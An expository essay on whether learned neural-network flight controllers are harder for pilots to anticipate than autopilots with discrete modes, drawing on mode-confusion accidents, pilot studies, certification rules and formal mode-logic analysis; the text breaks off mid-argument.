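# Are continuous learned controllers harder to anticipate than automation with discrete modes?

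## Modes, learned policies and what it means to anticipate them

An autopilot may hold a compass heading, follow a radio beam down to the runway or climb at a fixed rate, and a display shows the crew which of these it is doing. Engineers call each of these states a mode. The mode determines which rule the system follows and how it responds to the pilot's inputs. A typical transport aircraft has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). The researchers added that the complex rules behind some vertical modes can make the flight path hard for pilots to anticipate. Crews have crashed aircraft because they believed the automation was in one mode when it was in another, an error that human-factors researchers call mode confusion.

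Some controllers have no modes. A neural network that engineers fit to recorded data, or train by trial and error, can take in the situation and return an action directly, with no named state in between. That might remove mode confusion, since the operator has no mode to be wrong about, but it might also leave the operator with nothing to base a prediction on. The dispute is over whether the person responsible for the machine can tell what it is about to do.

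### A level-off in three modes

Suppose air traffic control has told the crew of a climbing aircraft to stop at 27,000 feet. The pilot turns a dial until a panel window reads 27,000, then selects vertical speed mode with a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute. These figures come from Rushby's *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001), which models the autopilot of a widely used airliner as a set of states and the rules for moving between them.

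In vertical speed mode, the autopilot responds only to the rate of climb. It does this through the pitch command, which raises or lowers the nose. A US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, describes a system where this command is proportional to the difference between the actual and selected vertical speeds. That rule alone would take the aircraft past 27,000 feet, so the autopilot also arms a second mode, altitude capture, which takes over when the aircraft is close enough to the selected altitude. In Rushby's example, this happens at 25,000 feet. Altitude capture levels the aircraft off, and the autopilot changes to altitude hold when the aircraft reaches the selected altitude. Another Army manual, *TM 55-1510-221-10*, describes a system where the pitch command in altitude hold is proportional to the altitude error, by a factor that varies with airspeed.

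Current equipment works in much the same way. The avionics maker Garmin explains in *Vertical Speed Mode* that selecting that mode automatically arms altitude capture. According to Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026), the change to altitude hold comes 50 feet from the selected altitude. The crew sees armed modes annunciated in white letters and active modes in green. The green annunciation flashes for up to ten seconds when capture begins, and the one for altitude hold flashes green for ten seconds when that mode takes over. The pilot presses no button for either change. Mode changes that the operator did not directly command are called indirect mode transitions.

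The mode also determines what the pilot's inputs do. In Rushby's autopilot, turning the altitude dial during vertical speed mode changes where the climb will end but not the climb rate. In Garmin's system, turning the dial during capture switches the autopilot to pitch hold mode and rearms capture for the new altitude.

Another Army manual, *TM 1-1510-223-10*, describes capture as asymptotic, meaning that the aircraft closes on the altitude ever more gently. The simplest law with that property sets the target vertical speed to the height still to climb divided by a time constant:

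v = (h_selected − h) / τ

With τ at one minute, the law commands 2,000 feet per minute when 2,000 feet remain. The aircraft is already climbing at that rate, so its climb rate doesn't jump at the 25,000-foot handover. At 26,000 feet the commanded rate is 1,000 feet per minute. The aircraft comes within 50 feet of its target τ ln 40, or about 3.7 minutes, after the handover. Real autopilots generally level off faster than this simplified law, but its numbers are easy to follow and good enough for comparing forecasts.

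### The same level-off flown by a learned policy

A learned policy replaces those three rules with one function. Let *s* stand for the situation: the height still to climb, the vertical speed, the airspeed, the angle of the nose and how fast that angle is changing. The policy π takes in *s* and returns an action, such as a pitch command:

action = π(s)

π is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions between them. Its output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand.

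One way to find them is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The engineers put the policy in a simulator with random weights, where it flies terrible climbs. They also write a scoring formula, the reward. It might take off a point for every hundred feet between the aircraft and its selected altitude, more for overshooting, and something for any lurch that passengers would feel. The training algorithm compares how well things went after each action with how well it had expected them to go, and shifts the weights to make the better-than-expected actions more likely. It does this over a great many simulated climbs. What it tries to make as large as possible is the expected sum of all rewards, with later ones counting slightly less:

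E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a little below 1

Another way to train the policy is by imitation. Engineers record pairs of situation and action from good pilots or an existing autopilot, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until π(s) is close to the recorded action. With either method, the designers supply a goal or examples and never write a rule for levelling off.

A passenger might notice no difference, since the nose still comes down as the aircraft approaches 27,000 feet and the aircraft settles there. But no line of the program corresponds to 25,000 feet. The policy might start easing the nose down at 24,700 feet on one flight and at 25,200 feet on the next, when the aircraft is flying a little slower. Nothing flashes on the panel, because no named state has changed. The pilot can still read the selected altitude and has good reason to expect the climb to end there, but has no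 statement of the rule now in force.

It matters more when something unusual happens. Suppose the pilot resets the dial to 25,500 feet while the aircraft is passing 26,000. The program of an autopilot with modes specifies what the aircraft will do, and a good manual would state it. With the learned policy, what the aircraft does depends on what the simulated climbs or the recordings contained, and on how the network interpolates between them.

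### Three meanings of "continuous"

People often call learned controllers continuous to contrast them with automation that has discrete modes. The word refers to three properties, and a controller can have some without the others.

"Continuous" can mean **graded outputs**, where the action may take any value in a range. Autopilots with modes have always had these. In vertical speed mode, the pitch command scales with the error, down to small fractions of a degree, yet the mode is named on the panel and the autopilot can leave it abruptly.

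It can mean **no jumps**, so that a small change in the situation produces only a small change in the action. Rushby's autopilot lacks this property even though its commands are graded. In the same climb, the pilot might set a new altitude while capture is active and the aircraft is passing 26,000 feet. If the new setting is 26,500 feet, the aircraft climbs to it and levels off. If it is 25,500 feet, the aircraft descends to it and levels off. If it is 24,500 feet, the aircraft climbs without limit. This happens because the autopilot stores the altitude at which capture began, 25,000 feet, and during a climb captures a new setting only if it is above that altitude. Lowering the setting by 200 feet, from 25,100 to 24,900, therefore changes the response from a descent that levels off to a climb without limit.

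The simplified level-off law is the opposite case, because the display marks a new mode but the command does not jump. The target is 2,000 feet per minute on both sides of the handover. A command that never jumps almost has to be graded, since one with only a few settings cannot change gradually. The nearest thing to an exception would be a trim system that shows its mode on the panel and moves one notch of a tenth of a degree at a time. Its output is discrete, but nobody in the cockpit would feel a jump.

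A neural network built from standard components, with a numerical output, is continuous in the strict mathematical sense, but its output may still change so steeply that a pilot could not distinguish the change from a jump. Local smoothness, which is how much the action changes for a small change in the input, is more useful to measure than continuity.

Finally, it can mean **no labels**, where the display doesn't name what the controller is doing. An unlabelled controller may still have discrete states inside. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* how MCAS bypassed an old safeguard. Pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser if the autopilot was driving it nose-down, but not if MCAS was, because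 the design disabled the cut-off switch whenever MCAS was active. The software had two sharply different states, and the pilots of the first aircraft to crash, in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. A learned policy that chose among three commands (climb, level, descend) would be similar, with no labels but with coarse outputs that often jumped.

The learned level-off policy has graded outputs and no mode labels. Measurements are needed to show whether it is free of jumps that a pilot would care about. Graded outputs matter least to the comparison, because automation with discrete modes has them too.

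### What counts as anticipation

Anticipation is the operator's correct forecast of what the controller will do next, over a stated time and to a stated precision. The term means very little unless both the time and the precision are specified.

Suppose the aircraft is at 24,000 feet, climbing at 2,000 feet per minute towards 27,000, and the simplified capture law will take over at 25,000. One pilot knows that capture is armed, while another believes that the climb will continue unchanged. For ten seconds ahead, both correctly forecast about 24,330 feet. For a minute ahead, the mistaken pilot expects 26,000 feet, which is still close to the actual 25,790. After two minutes the aircraft will be near 26,550 feet, but the mistaken pilot expects 28,000 and is about to make an unnecessary correction. Whether that pilot can anticipate the autopilot depends on how far ahead the forecast must go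 and how much error is acceptable.

How hard a controller is to anticipate also depends on what the operator is trying to forecast. An operator may want to know the controller's next action, the vehicle's path over the next minute, or the conditions under which the controller will stop doing its job. Skill at forecasting one of these does not bring skill at the others. In gusty air, the pitch command changes constantly and no pilot could predict the next movement, but the path stays easy to forecast because the controller keeps correcting for the gusts. Engineers call the controller and the vehicle together a closed loop because each action changes the situation to which the next action responds.

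A pilot who has watched a controller fly many ordinary climbs may still not know what it will do when a sensor gives it bad data. With modes, the designer can at least specify the response in advance. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* states that when the data behind a mode become invalid, the system falls back to a default mode for the affected axis and flashes an amber annunciation. A neural network returns an action for any numbers it receives, so unless the engineers add a separate check, nothing signals that its inputs have become invalid.

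How well someone can forecast a system also depends on what information they have. Rushby's autopilot is an ordinary deterministic program, and its designers could work out every move. Pilots cannot, because the display never shows the altitude at which capture began. A mental model is what an operator believes about how a system behaves and uses to forecast it, and Rushby concludes that no mental model built from the displayed information could track this autopilot accurately. Barshi and colleagues likewise describe the 737 MAX trim system as completely predictable to its designer and unpredictable to its pilots. A learned policy whose weights no longer change is often deterministic too, and an engineer can run it in a simulator to see what it will do, but that doesn't help a pilot who has to predict its behavior in her head.

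Pilots were asking for this kind of foresight long before the question involved learned controllers. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines by Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. Barshi and colleagues credit Wiener with observing that pilots wanted answers to four questions: what the automation is doing now, why it is doing it, how they got into this state, and what it will do next. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) extends Wiener's list and includes complaints, such as that changes can creep in unless you stare at the thing.

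Only the question about what the automation will do next concerns anticipation. "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?" are about the past, and pilots tend to ask them after the aircraft has already done something odd. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly notice a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through a target altitude without levelling off, and that this may not leave enough time to recover. An explanation at that point can be accurate but too late. It helps anticipation only to the extent that it improves the next forecast. A pilot can also anticipate correctly without an explanation, for example by knowing for certain that the aircraft will level off at 27,000 feet while knowing nothing about the control law that makes it do so.

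### What certification asks for

US design rules for transport aircraft require the "operationally-relevant behavior" of equipment that the crew uses in flight to be "predictable and unambiguous". The design must also let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task (14 CFR 25.1302(c), current text in eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*). EASA, the European aviation safety agency, adopted a counterpart, CS 25.1302(c), some years earlier in almost identical words.

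The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added the American paragraph with a final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), to reduce design-related crew errors and align American and European standards. During the consultation, the aircraft maker Cessna objected that the criteria were highly subjective and that different offices would interpret them differently. The FAA replied that the differences came from having no criteria, and that its guidance would reduce them.

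That guidance is advisory circular AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which has the same title as the rule. The FAA takes "predictable and unambiguous" to mean that a qualified crew "can know what the system is doing and why". To operate the system safely, the crew should have enough information about what it will do, under foreseeable circumstances, after they act or the situation changes. The FAA distinguishes this from knowing the system's internal logic, and says that pilots need to know how to use a system and what its limits are but don't need the computer code. For automated systems that the crew supervises, displays should give feedback on the present state, on what the system is trying to achieve and on future states. The FAA explains this last item with a question that Wiener's pilots would have recognised, "What is it going to do next?"

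Neither the American nor the European paragraph mentions modes. The circular mentions them often, mostly as a hazard to manage. The FAA observes that behaviour which depends on mode transitions the crew does not understand or expect has contributed to incidents and accidents. It therefore recommends simple designs, continuous display of the current mode, and clear annunciation of any change the crew did not command. This advice covers how to handle modes where a system has them. The circular is not binding, and an applicant may propose another method for the FAA to approve.

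So a learned level-off policy could in principle comply without having any modes, though some of the guidance fits it badly. The FAA asks for displays to show future states "scheduled by the automated system". An armed altitude capture is such a state, with a name and a trigger, and a display can show it in a few white letters. A policy of the form π(s) doesn't schedule future states, so its designers would have to produce the forecast some other way, perhaps by running the policy forward in an onboard simulation and drawing the resulting path.

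The FAA exempts what it calls automatic systems, which need little or no human interaction, from the paragraph. Its examples are yaw dampers, which suppress the side-to-side swing of the tail, and digital engine controls. A neural network doing the work of a yaw damper would probably be exempt from the predictability requirement, while one that flies the level-off under a pilot's supervision would not.

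The rule and the circular also don't set a time span or a margin of error. An applicant has to argue that the crew can forecast well enough for the task, usually with simulator trials. The FAA warns that a trial in which crews make no mistakes may only mean that the scenarios were too simple. Choosing hard enough scenarios is itself difficult for a controller with no list of modes to work through.

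## How discrete modes mislead pilots

The definition of mode confusion quoted in AeroSafety World also covers crews who know which mode is active but misunderstand what it does. A better display can correct a wrong belief about which mode is active, but a pilot who doesn't know what a mode does has to learn it. The two errors often occur together, because a pilot who doesn't understand the mode logic doesn't know when to expect a mode change.

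### From a knob to a wrong forecast

Discrete modes can mislead pilots when the meaning of an input depends on the mode. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner whose pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle (the slope of the path in degrees) through the same display. The digits for 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same, and only a separate indication shows which one the autopilot will follow.

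Discrete modes do little harm while the pilot knows which one is active. Early automated devices made that fairly easy, since they changed mode only when the operator told them to and showed the mode in one place. On a modern airliner, the mode can also change when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, when a protection cuts in to keep the speed safe, or as a side effect of an earlier entry. A failure can also change the mode, as on Air France 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed readings became unreliable.

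An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990 after an indirect mode transition. According to Sarter and Woods, the aircraft was in open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the selected speed by lowering the nose, regardless of altitude limits programmed earlier. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways. Two involved pulling a knob, and the third, which contributed to the crash, was to select a lower altitude while the autopilot was capturing the previous one. Capture had begun because the aircraft had come within 200 feet of the earlier target, so dialling in a lower altitude changed the mode as well as the target.

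Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know capture had started, so he would have expected no mode change and had no reason to look for one. Pilots can't watch the annunciations for a whole flight. They look when they expect something to change, so they are least likely to see the annunciation of a transition they don't expect. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, with the engines still at idle.

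A wrong forecast can go unnoticed for a long time because an aircraft changes its path slowly, a programmed system may run through a long sequence before it does anything odd, and some designs have removed cues such as moving throttles. Woods and Sarter later concluded that crews are most at risk of such surprises when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, their mental models have gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing. All three conditions were present at Bangalore.

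### Twenty pilots and a flight management system

A flight management system stores the planned route and can fly it by working through a series of targets. Sarter and Woods collected pilots' reports of trouble with this system and watched pilots train on it. They then based a simulated flight on the problems they found.

Twenty airline pilots each flew the hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for an airline and had an average of about 1,000 hours in aircraft with computer-driven displays. The other six were finishing their conversion training and had no hours in such aircraft. An instructor acted as the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and said. The researchers asked most of their questions at quiet moments during the flight.

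Fewer than six of the twenty had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about what the automation would do by itself or how to get out of a mode:

| What the researchers asked | Pilots with a full answer |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 |
| The two main autothrottle annunciations during the takeoff roll | 5 of 20 |
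| The altitude below which go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| All three ways to leave approach mode once it has captured the landing beams | 3 of 20 |
| How the system holds speed in one type of programmed descent | 9 of 20 |
| How it holds speed in the other type | 8 of 20 |

The takeoff question shows how a wrong prediction leads to a wrong action. On this aircraft the autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, then stops driving them so the pilot can move them by hand. A pilot who abandons the takeoff at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again after he pulls them back. Sixteen pilots left that step out. When asked directly about the autothrottle, three of them saw the omission, and two more weren't sure but said they would hold the levers back. Of the four who disconnected it at once,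 one believed this was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

Sarter and Woods also asked about an indirect mode transition during a climb. If the pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches to level change mode to keep the airspeed safe. Nine of the fourteen experienced pilots could say what would happen, but none of the six trainees could. Trainees were also more likely to enter a new target without engaging a mode to pursue it, and then find that the aircraft didn't respond. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in all, while only two experienced pilots did, once each.

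Late in the flight, the researchers disabled the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The display showed the failure by removing the glideslope indicator and the steering bars. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display, and about half did not know what the automation would do next.

These figures don't show how often ordinary flights go wrong. The researchers chose the questions because earlier pilots had struggled with those points, and a pilot who cannot recite an annunciation may still know what the aircraft will do. The autothrottle answers are stronger evidence of a problem, because most of the pilots described a procedure that could have failed. Three pilots could explain the autothrottle's modes afterwards but had not applied that knowledge when they needed it. The pilots were also poor judges of the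 gaps in their own knowledge, and one said in the debriefing, "I never knew that I did not know this."

### Whether pilots look at the annunciations

A pilot who misses a mode transition may not have looked at the annunciation, or may have looked and not taken it in. Questioning pilots cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers next recorded where pilots look. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, described an experiment that Boeing ran with NASA and with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois.

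Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each flew a simulator for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They used real airline checklists while equipment recorded their eye movements, and an experimenter acted as the other pilot. Air traffic control gave instructions that took the aircraft out of its programmed modes, so that the pilot had to restore them. The experimenters also planned three changes to the annunciations themselves, two to the pitch mode and one to the autothrottle mode, to see whether the pilot would notice. Near the end the glideslope failed, again by disappearing from the display. After the flight, each pilot took a test of their understanding of the automation.

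The pilots looked at basic flight parameters, such as airspeed and altitude, far more than at indications of how they had set up the automation. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often failed to notice when a mode changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode annunciation without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Their focus on airspeed and altitude is understandable, since these show whether the aircraft is safe now, but they are a poor guide to what it will do in the next minute if the mode has just changed.

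Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot may look at an indication without understanding it, or know something without having looked at it, for instance because a colleague called it out. The experiment's evidence is therefore strongest where the eye data and the pilot's behaviour agree, as when a pilot neither looks at a changed annunciation nor reacts to it.

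In the talk, Mumaw treated pilots' monitoring as driven by their knowledge. Pilots had no clear guidance on how to scan these displays, so what they checked depended on what they expected the system to do. The problem is partly circular because pilots need the annunciations to predict what the automation will do, but without a prediction they don't know when to look at them.

### Strasbourg, 1992

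On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach called for a descent of about 3.3 degrees. A button switched the autopilot between two pairs of modes, heading with vertical speed or track with flight path angle. The display window would read −3.3 for this descent in flight path angle mode, but in vertical speed mode it showed hundreds of feet per minute, so −33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

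To compare the two, multiply the ground speed by the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so a 3.3-degree path needs

descent rate = ground speed in knots × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 5.84 × ground speed in knots

According to the French commission of inquiry, the aircraft should have descended at about 800 feet per minute, which corresponds to a ground speed of about 137 knots on a 3.3-degree path. At that speed, descending at 3,300 feet per minute gives a slope of about 13 degrees, four times as steep. Even at 190 knots, a 3.3-degree path needs only about 1,110 feet per minute, a third of the actual rate. At 137 knots, a pilot who believed the aircraft was on a 3.3-degree path would have expected it to descend 400 feet in thirty seconds, but at 3,300 feet per minute it would descend 1,650 feet.

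The commission concluded that the aircraft began its descent at the right point but at far too high a rate, and that the crew did not correct it. It did not determine with certainty why, though many retellings treat the mode mix-up as established. It thought confusion between the vertical modes rather probable, either because the crew forgot to press the button or because pressing it did not have the intended effect. It also listed the possibility that the crew had simply selected the wrong value, and it considered a fault in the panel highly unlikely. The crew had also revised their approach plan late and were busy lining up the aircraft and preparing it for landing when the descent began. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits.

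Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested nearly the same error in a simulator. Twelve active airline pilots flew landing approaches in flight path angle mode, using both a head-up display and the normal instruments. On one approach an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the twelve failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. The result shows that pilots who believe the mode is right can overlook the aircraft's behaviour as well as the annunciation. It doesn't show how often pilots would make the error themselves, because the experimenter introduced it.

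### How often it happens

Counts of mode confusion are easy to find, but rates are not. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites a 1999 survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, in which 73% of 1,268 pilots said they had at some time inadvertently selected a wrong mode, and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. It also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that attributed 184 incidents in NASA's reporting system to problems of mode awareness. *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* (Butler, Miller and colleagues) gives the same total for a 1995 list in *Aviation Week* that included the Bangalore and Strasbourg crashes.

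The newest of these counts comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008). The team, which includes US regulators and the aviation industry, collected 480 incident and accident reports from US airline operations and studied 50 from the preceding five years in detail. In almost all the cases, the crew either did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to use it to correct the error. None of the 50 crews got the aircraft back on its intended path in good time.

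The team picked the 50 cases because something had gone wrong with mode awareness or with the aircraft's speed and height, so they don't include flights on which crews caught the error. Woods and Sarter describe many coordination problems in simulators, occasional and mostly harmless ones in line flying, and a few that contribute to accidents. They credit pilots' skill for much of the decrease. Surveys can also miss errors that pilots never noticed, and the 1993 debriefings suggest this may happen. The evidence supports calling mode confusion a persistent hazard, but it doesn't give the frequency per flight, and all of it predates much of the present fleet.

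### Searching the mode logic

Engineers can look for confusing features before anyone flies the aircraft, because mode logic consists mostly of variables with a few possible values each. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow about a billion combinations, too many to check by hand. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, can often check them all. It reports whether a stated property always holds and gives a counterexample if it doesn't.

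One feature worth searching for is a hidden mode, where the system is in one of two states that look identical to the operator but respond differently to the same event. If x₁ and x₂ are the two states and u is the event, this means

display(x₁) = display(x₂), but response(x₁, u) ≠ response(x₂, u)

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) illustrates this problem with an incident from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the setting. He then took an exit ramp and lifted his foot, expecting the car to keep slowing. Just below 40 the cruise control took over, and he lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

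The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was merely switched on or was engaged with the driver overriding it. If the driver lifts his foot, the car slows steadily when the cruise control is only switched on, but gets power again at 40 when it is engaged. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the cruise control couldn't tell from the controls which would happen. They assume that the driver doesn't remember his earlier actions. This is a demanding standard, since a driver who remembered them could have predicted correctly, but it suits a car that someone may drive for miles after touching the button.

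Joshi and colleagues applied a systematic version of this test to a realistic specification of a flight guidance system, the part of the automation that contains the mode logic. For each button, they wrote down what they thought it did to each part of the system, then tried to prove it with a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs. When the proof failed, the unproved cases showed what they had missed, and they revised the statement until the proof succeeded. The final statement listed everything the button's effect depended on. They then checked whether the pilot could see every item on the list.

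The switch for the flight director, which draws steering cues on the pilot's display, failed that check. If the mode annunciations are off, pressing the switch turns them on. If they are on, they stay on when any of these holds:

- the pilot's own flight director was off before the press
- the aircraft is flying too fast
- the autopilot is engaged
- the other pilot's flight director is on

Otherwise the annunciations turn off. The pilot can see the first three conditions on his own display or hear an alarm, but he has to look across at the other pilot's display for the last. Unless he does, he cannot tell whether pressing the switch will blank the annunciations. Joshi and colleagues thought this was probably a minor hazard and used it to show that the method works.

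They used the same tools to list every way into roll mode, a default that becomes active when another mode drops out. They started with nineteen known ways and found two more when they tried to prove that there were no others. Nobody familiar with the specification had written the full list unaided. They also proved that, in their model, any two different mode configurations produce different annunciations, a much stronger assurance than a pilot could give after any number of simulator sessions.

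Butler and colleagues, at NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, showed how to find indirect mode transitions with a theorem prover. They asked it to prove that the mode never changes without crew input. The proof failed, as they expected, and the failure showed that if the aircraft flies too fast while the flight director is off, the flight director switches on and the system enters roll and pitch modes. An engineer can then decide whether to remove that transition, annunciate it more clearly or teach pilots about it.

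The search finds only features that have confused people before, and only studies of pilots can show which features those are. It also covers only what the model contains. Butler and colleagues cite the crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse on 30 June 1994, in which the autopilot unexpectedly changed to altitude capture during a simulated engine failure. That mode lacked the protection against excessive pitch that all the others had. To catch this, the model would have needed the control laws as well as the rules for changing mode. Control laws involve continuous quantities, and Joshi and colleagues note that their tools did so well because the mode logic had almost none.

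### Teaching and displaying a finite list

The searches show the main advantage of named modes, which is that people can list them all. Sarter and Woods could grade their pilots' forecasts because the 737's mode logic supplied the correct answers, and a training department can teach from the same list. Airlines also use the names in the cockpit, where crews can only call out transitions that have names. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team recommends routines in which pilots call out each mode change, check the annunciation after every entry and keep track of which mode is active and which is armed.

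The 1993 results partly support the view that pilots can learn this material. The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on the change out of vertical speed mode and on remembering to engage a mode, but not on most of the other problem tasks, so flying the line leaves large gaps. Mumaw blamed part of this on the conversion courses, which taught pilots how to operate the automation but too little about why a mode exists and when to use it. Pilots had to learn the rest in service, where feedback was poor and the system's behaviour could look inconsistent. Many settled on a few familiar procedures and relied on simplified versions of the mode logic.

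Rare transitions are the hardest to teach because a pilot may go years without meeting one. Better displays could help. Sarter and Woods suggested signaling mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy. They also suggested displaying a trace of what the automation has done and is about to do, though they noted that it would have to allow for events that have not happened yet. They recommended having fewer modes as well, although customers ask for more and each new mode usually makes some task more efficient.

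The Commercial Aviation Safety Team advises crews who have lost track of what the automation is doing to switch to a more direct level of automation instead of trying to fix the problem at the current one. For example, they can select a heading and altitude instead of following the programmed route, and if necessary fly by hand until the aircraft is back on its path. The team found that crews who changed level without understanding the problem often made matters worse, so the advice only works if pilots already know which modes are simpler and what each one will do.

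## The argument for removing modes and the argument against it

If pilots crash because they are wrong about the mode, one remedy is to build controllers that have no modes. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the discrete state the operator believes the system is in and the state it is really in.
2. A learned policy has no such discrete state.
3. Nothing else in a learned policy plays the same part.

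So replacing modes with a learned policy makes mode confusion disappear.

The argument against removal begins with how people predict machines:

1. People anticipate a machine by using a compact description of what it does.
2. Modes supply a description of that kind.
3. A learned policy supplies none, and its actions vary with more inputs than a person can track.

So a learned policy is harder to anticipate than automation with modes.

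Both conclusions could be true at once, because mode confusion is only one way to mispredict what the automation will do. A passenger who has never heard of vertical speed mode can't be confused about it, but also can't predict when the climb will start to ease off. Removing modes helps the pilot only if the old errors don't come back in another form, so the argument for removal depends heavily on the premise that nothing else functions as a mode.

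The argument's first premise also leaves out crews who know the active mode but misunderstand it, and a pilot can misunderstand a learned policy too. The premise that a learned policy has no discrete state is true of the policy but seldom of the whole aircraft, because the pilot can switch the policy on and off. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes an MD-82 that crashed short of the runway at Urumqi. Its autopilot disconnected during the approach, then reconnected in vertical speed mode and held a descent of 800 feet per minute. A learned policy would have had no vertical speed mode to reconnect in, but it could still have disconnected and reconnected.

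### An autopilot with its mode display taped over

Suppose an engineer tapes over the mode annunciations before the climb to 27,000 feet. The autopilot runs the same program, but to the pilot it now resembles a learned policy, since the aircraft climbs, eases off and levels out without any mode names showing. A pilot who thinks vertical speed mode is still active at 25,500 feet, when altitude capture has already taken over, is wrong with or without the tape, but the tape removes his best chance of finding out. In a system like Garmin's, if he turns the altitude dial expecting only to change where the climb ends, he also switches the autopilot to pitch hold.

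So taking away the names does not take away the error. The state behind the names has to go as well.

Pilots already miss many of the mode changes that the display shows. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a 2004 paper by Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing, who reported that pilots fail to detect 30–40 percent of mode changes, although a green box highlights each one.

A pilot with no mode names might watch the aircraft more closely and forecast from its path, but one crew's report to NASA from December 2007, which Rosenkrans reprints, gives some reason for doubt. Their Boeing 737-700 was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The jolt changed the roll mode from heading select to control wheel steering, in which the autopilot no longer turns to a selected heading. The aircraft flew past 325 degrees, and neither pilot noticed until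 an air traffic controller corrected them. They were about 70 degrees off course, with the heading in plain view. This is a single report, and a crew without mode names might have relied less on the autopilot, but a visible path clearly doesn't guarantee that pilots will notice a deviation.

Now suppose the engineer also replaces the program with a neural network trained to copy its commands from moment to moment. No variable in the network represents altitude capture, but if the copy is good, the aircraft does the same things at the same heights, and a pilot who expected the climb to continue is just as surprised. By definition he no longer has mode confusion, because there is no mode to be wrong about, but he predicts the aircraft's behavior no better than before.

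The copy would fail in one respect, and that failure favours removing modes. Rushby's autopilot stores the altitude at which capture began, and its response to a new setting depends on that number. A policy of the form π(s), with fixed weights and no randomness, stores nothing between one moment and the next, so it acts identically in identical situations, whatever happened earlier. The cruise control that surprised Degani on the exit ramp was using a speed he had set some ten miles before, and a controller without memory could not have surprised him that way.

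This is a real advantage, but it comes from the lack of memory, not from smooth outputs or missing labels. Designers of automation with modes could get some of the same advantage by showing the pilot every stored value. A learned policy loses it once designers add memory, which they often do when the sensors don't capture the whole situation.

### A policy that depends on an unseen weight

An aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and a controller may have to work from an estimate of its weight. Suppose a learned policy levels off more gently when that estimate is high. Its behaviour happens to fit the simplified level-off law, except that the time constant τ now grows with the estimated weight *m*:

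τ = m / 60, with m in tonnes and τ in minutes

The pilot can't see *m*. On most flights it has been near 60 tonnes, so τ has been one minute, and he forecasts using that value. Today the estimate is 90 tonnes, perhaps because someone entered a wrong figure before departure, and τ is a minute and a half.

At 2,000 feet per minute, the levelling-off begins 2,000τ feet below the selected altitude. That is now 24,000 feet, where the pilot expects 25,000. One minute after passing 24,000 feet, he expects to be at 25,790 and is at about 25,460. After two minutes he expects 26,550 and is at 26,210. The gap is widest after a minute and a half:

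largest gap ≈ 736 × (τ − 1) feet

With τ at 1.5 minutes, this is about 370 feet. The gap then closes because the forecast and the aircraft both end up at 27,000 feet.

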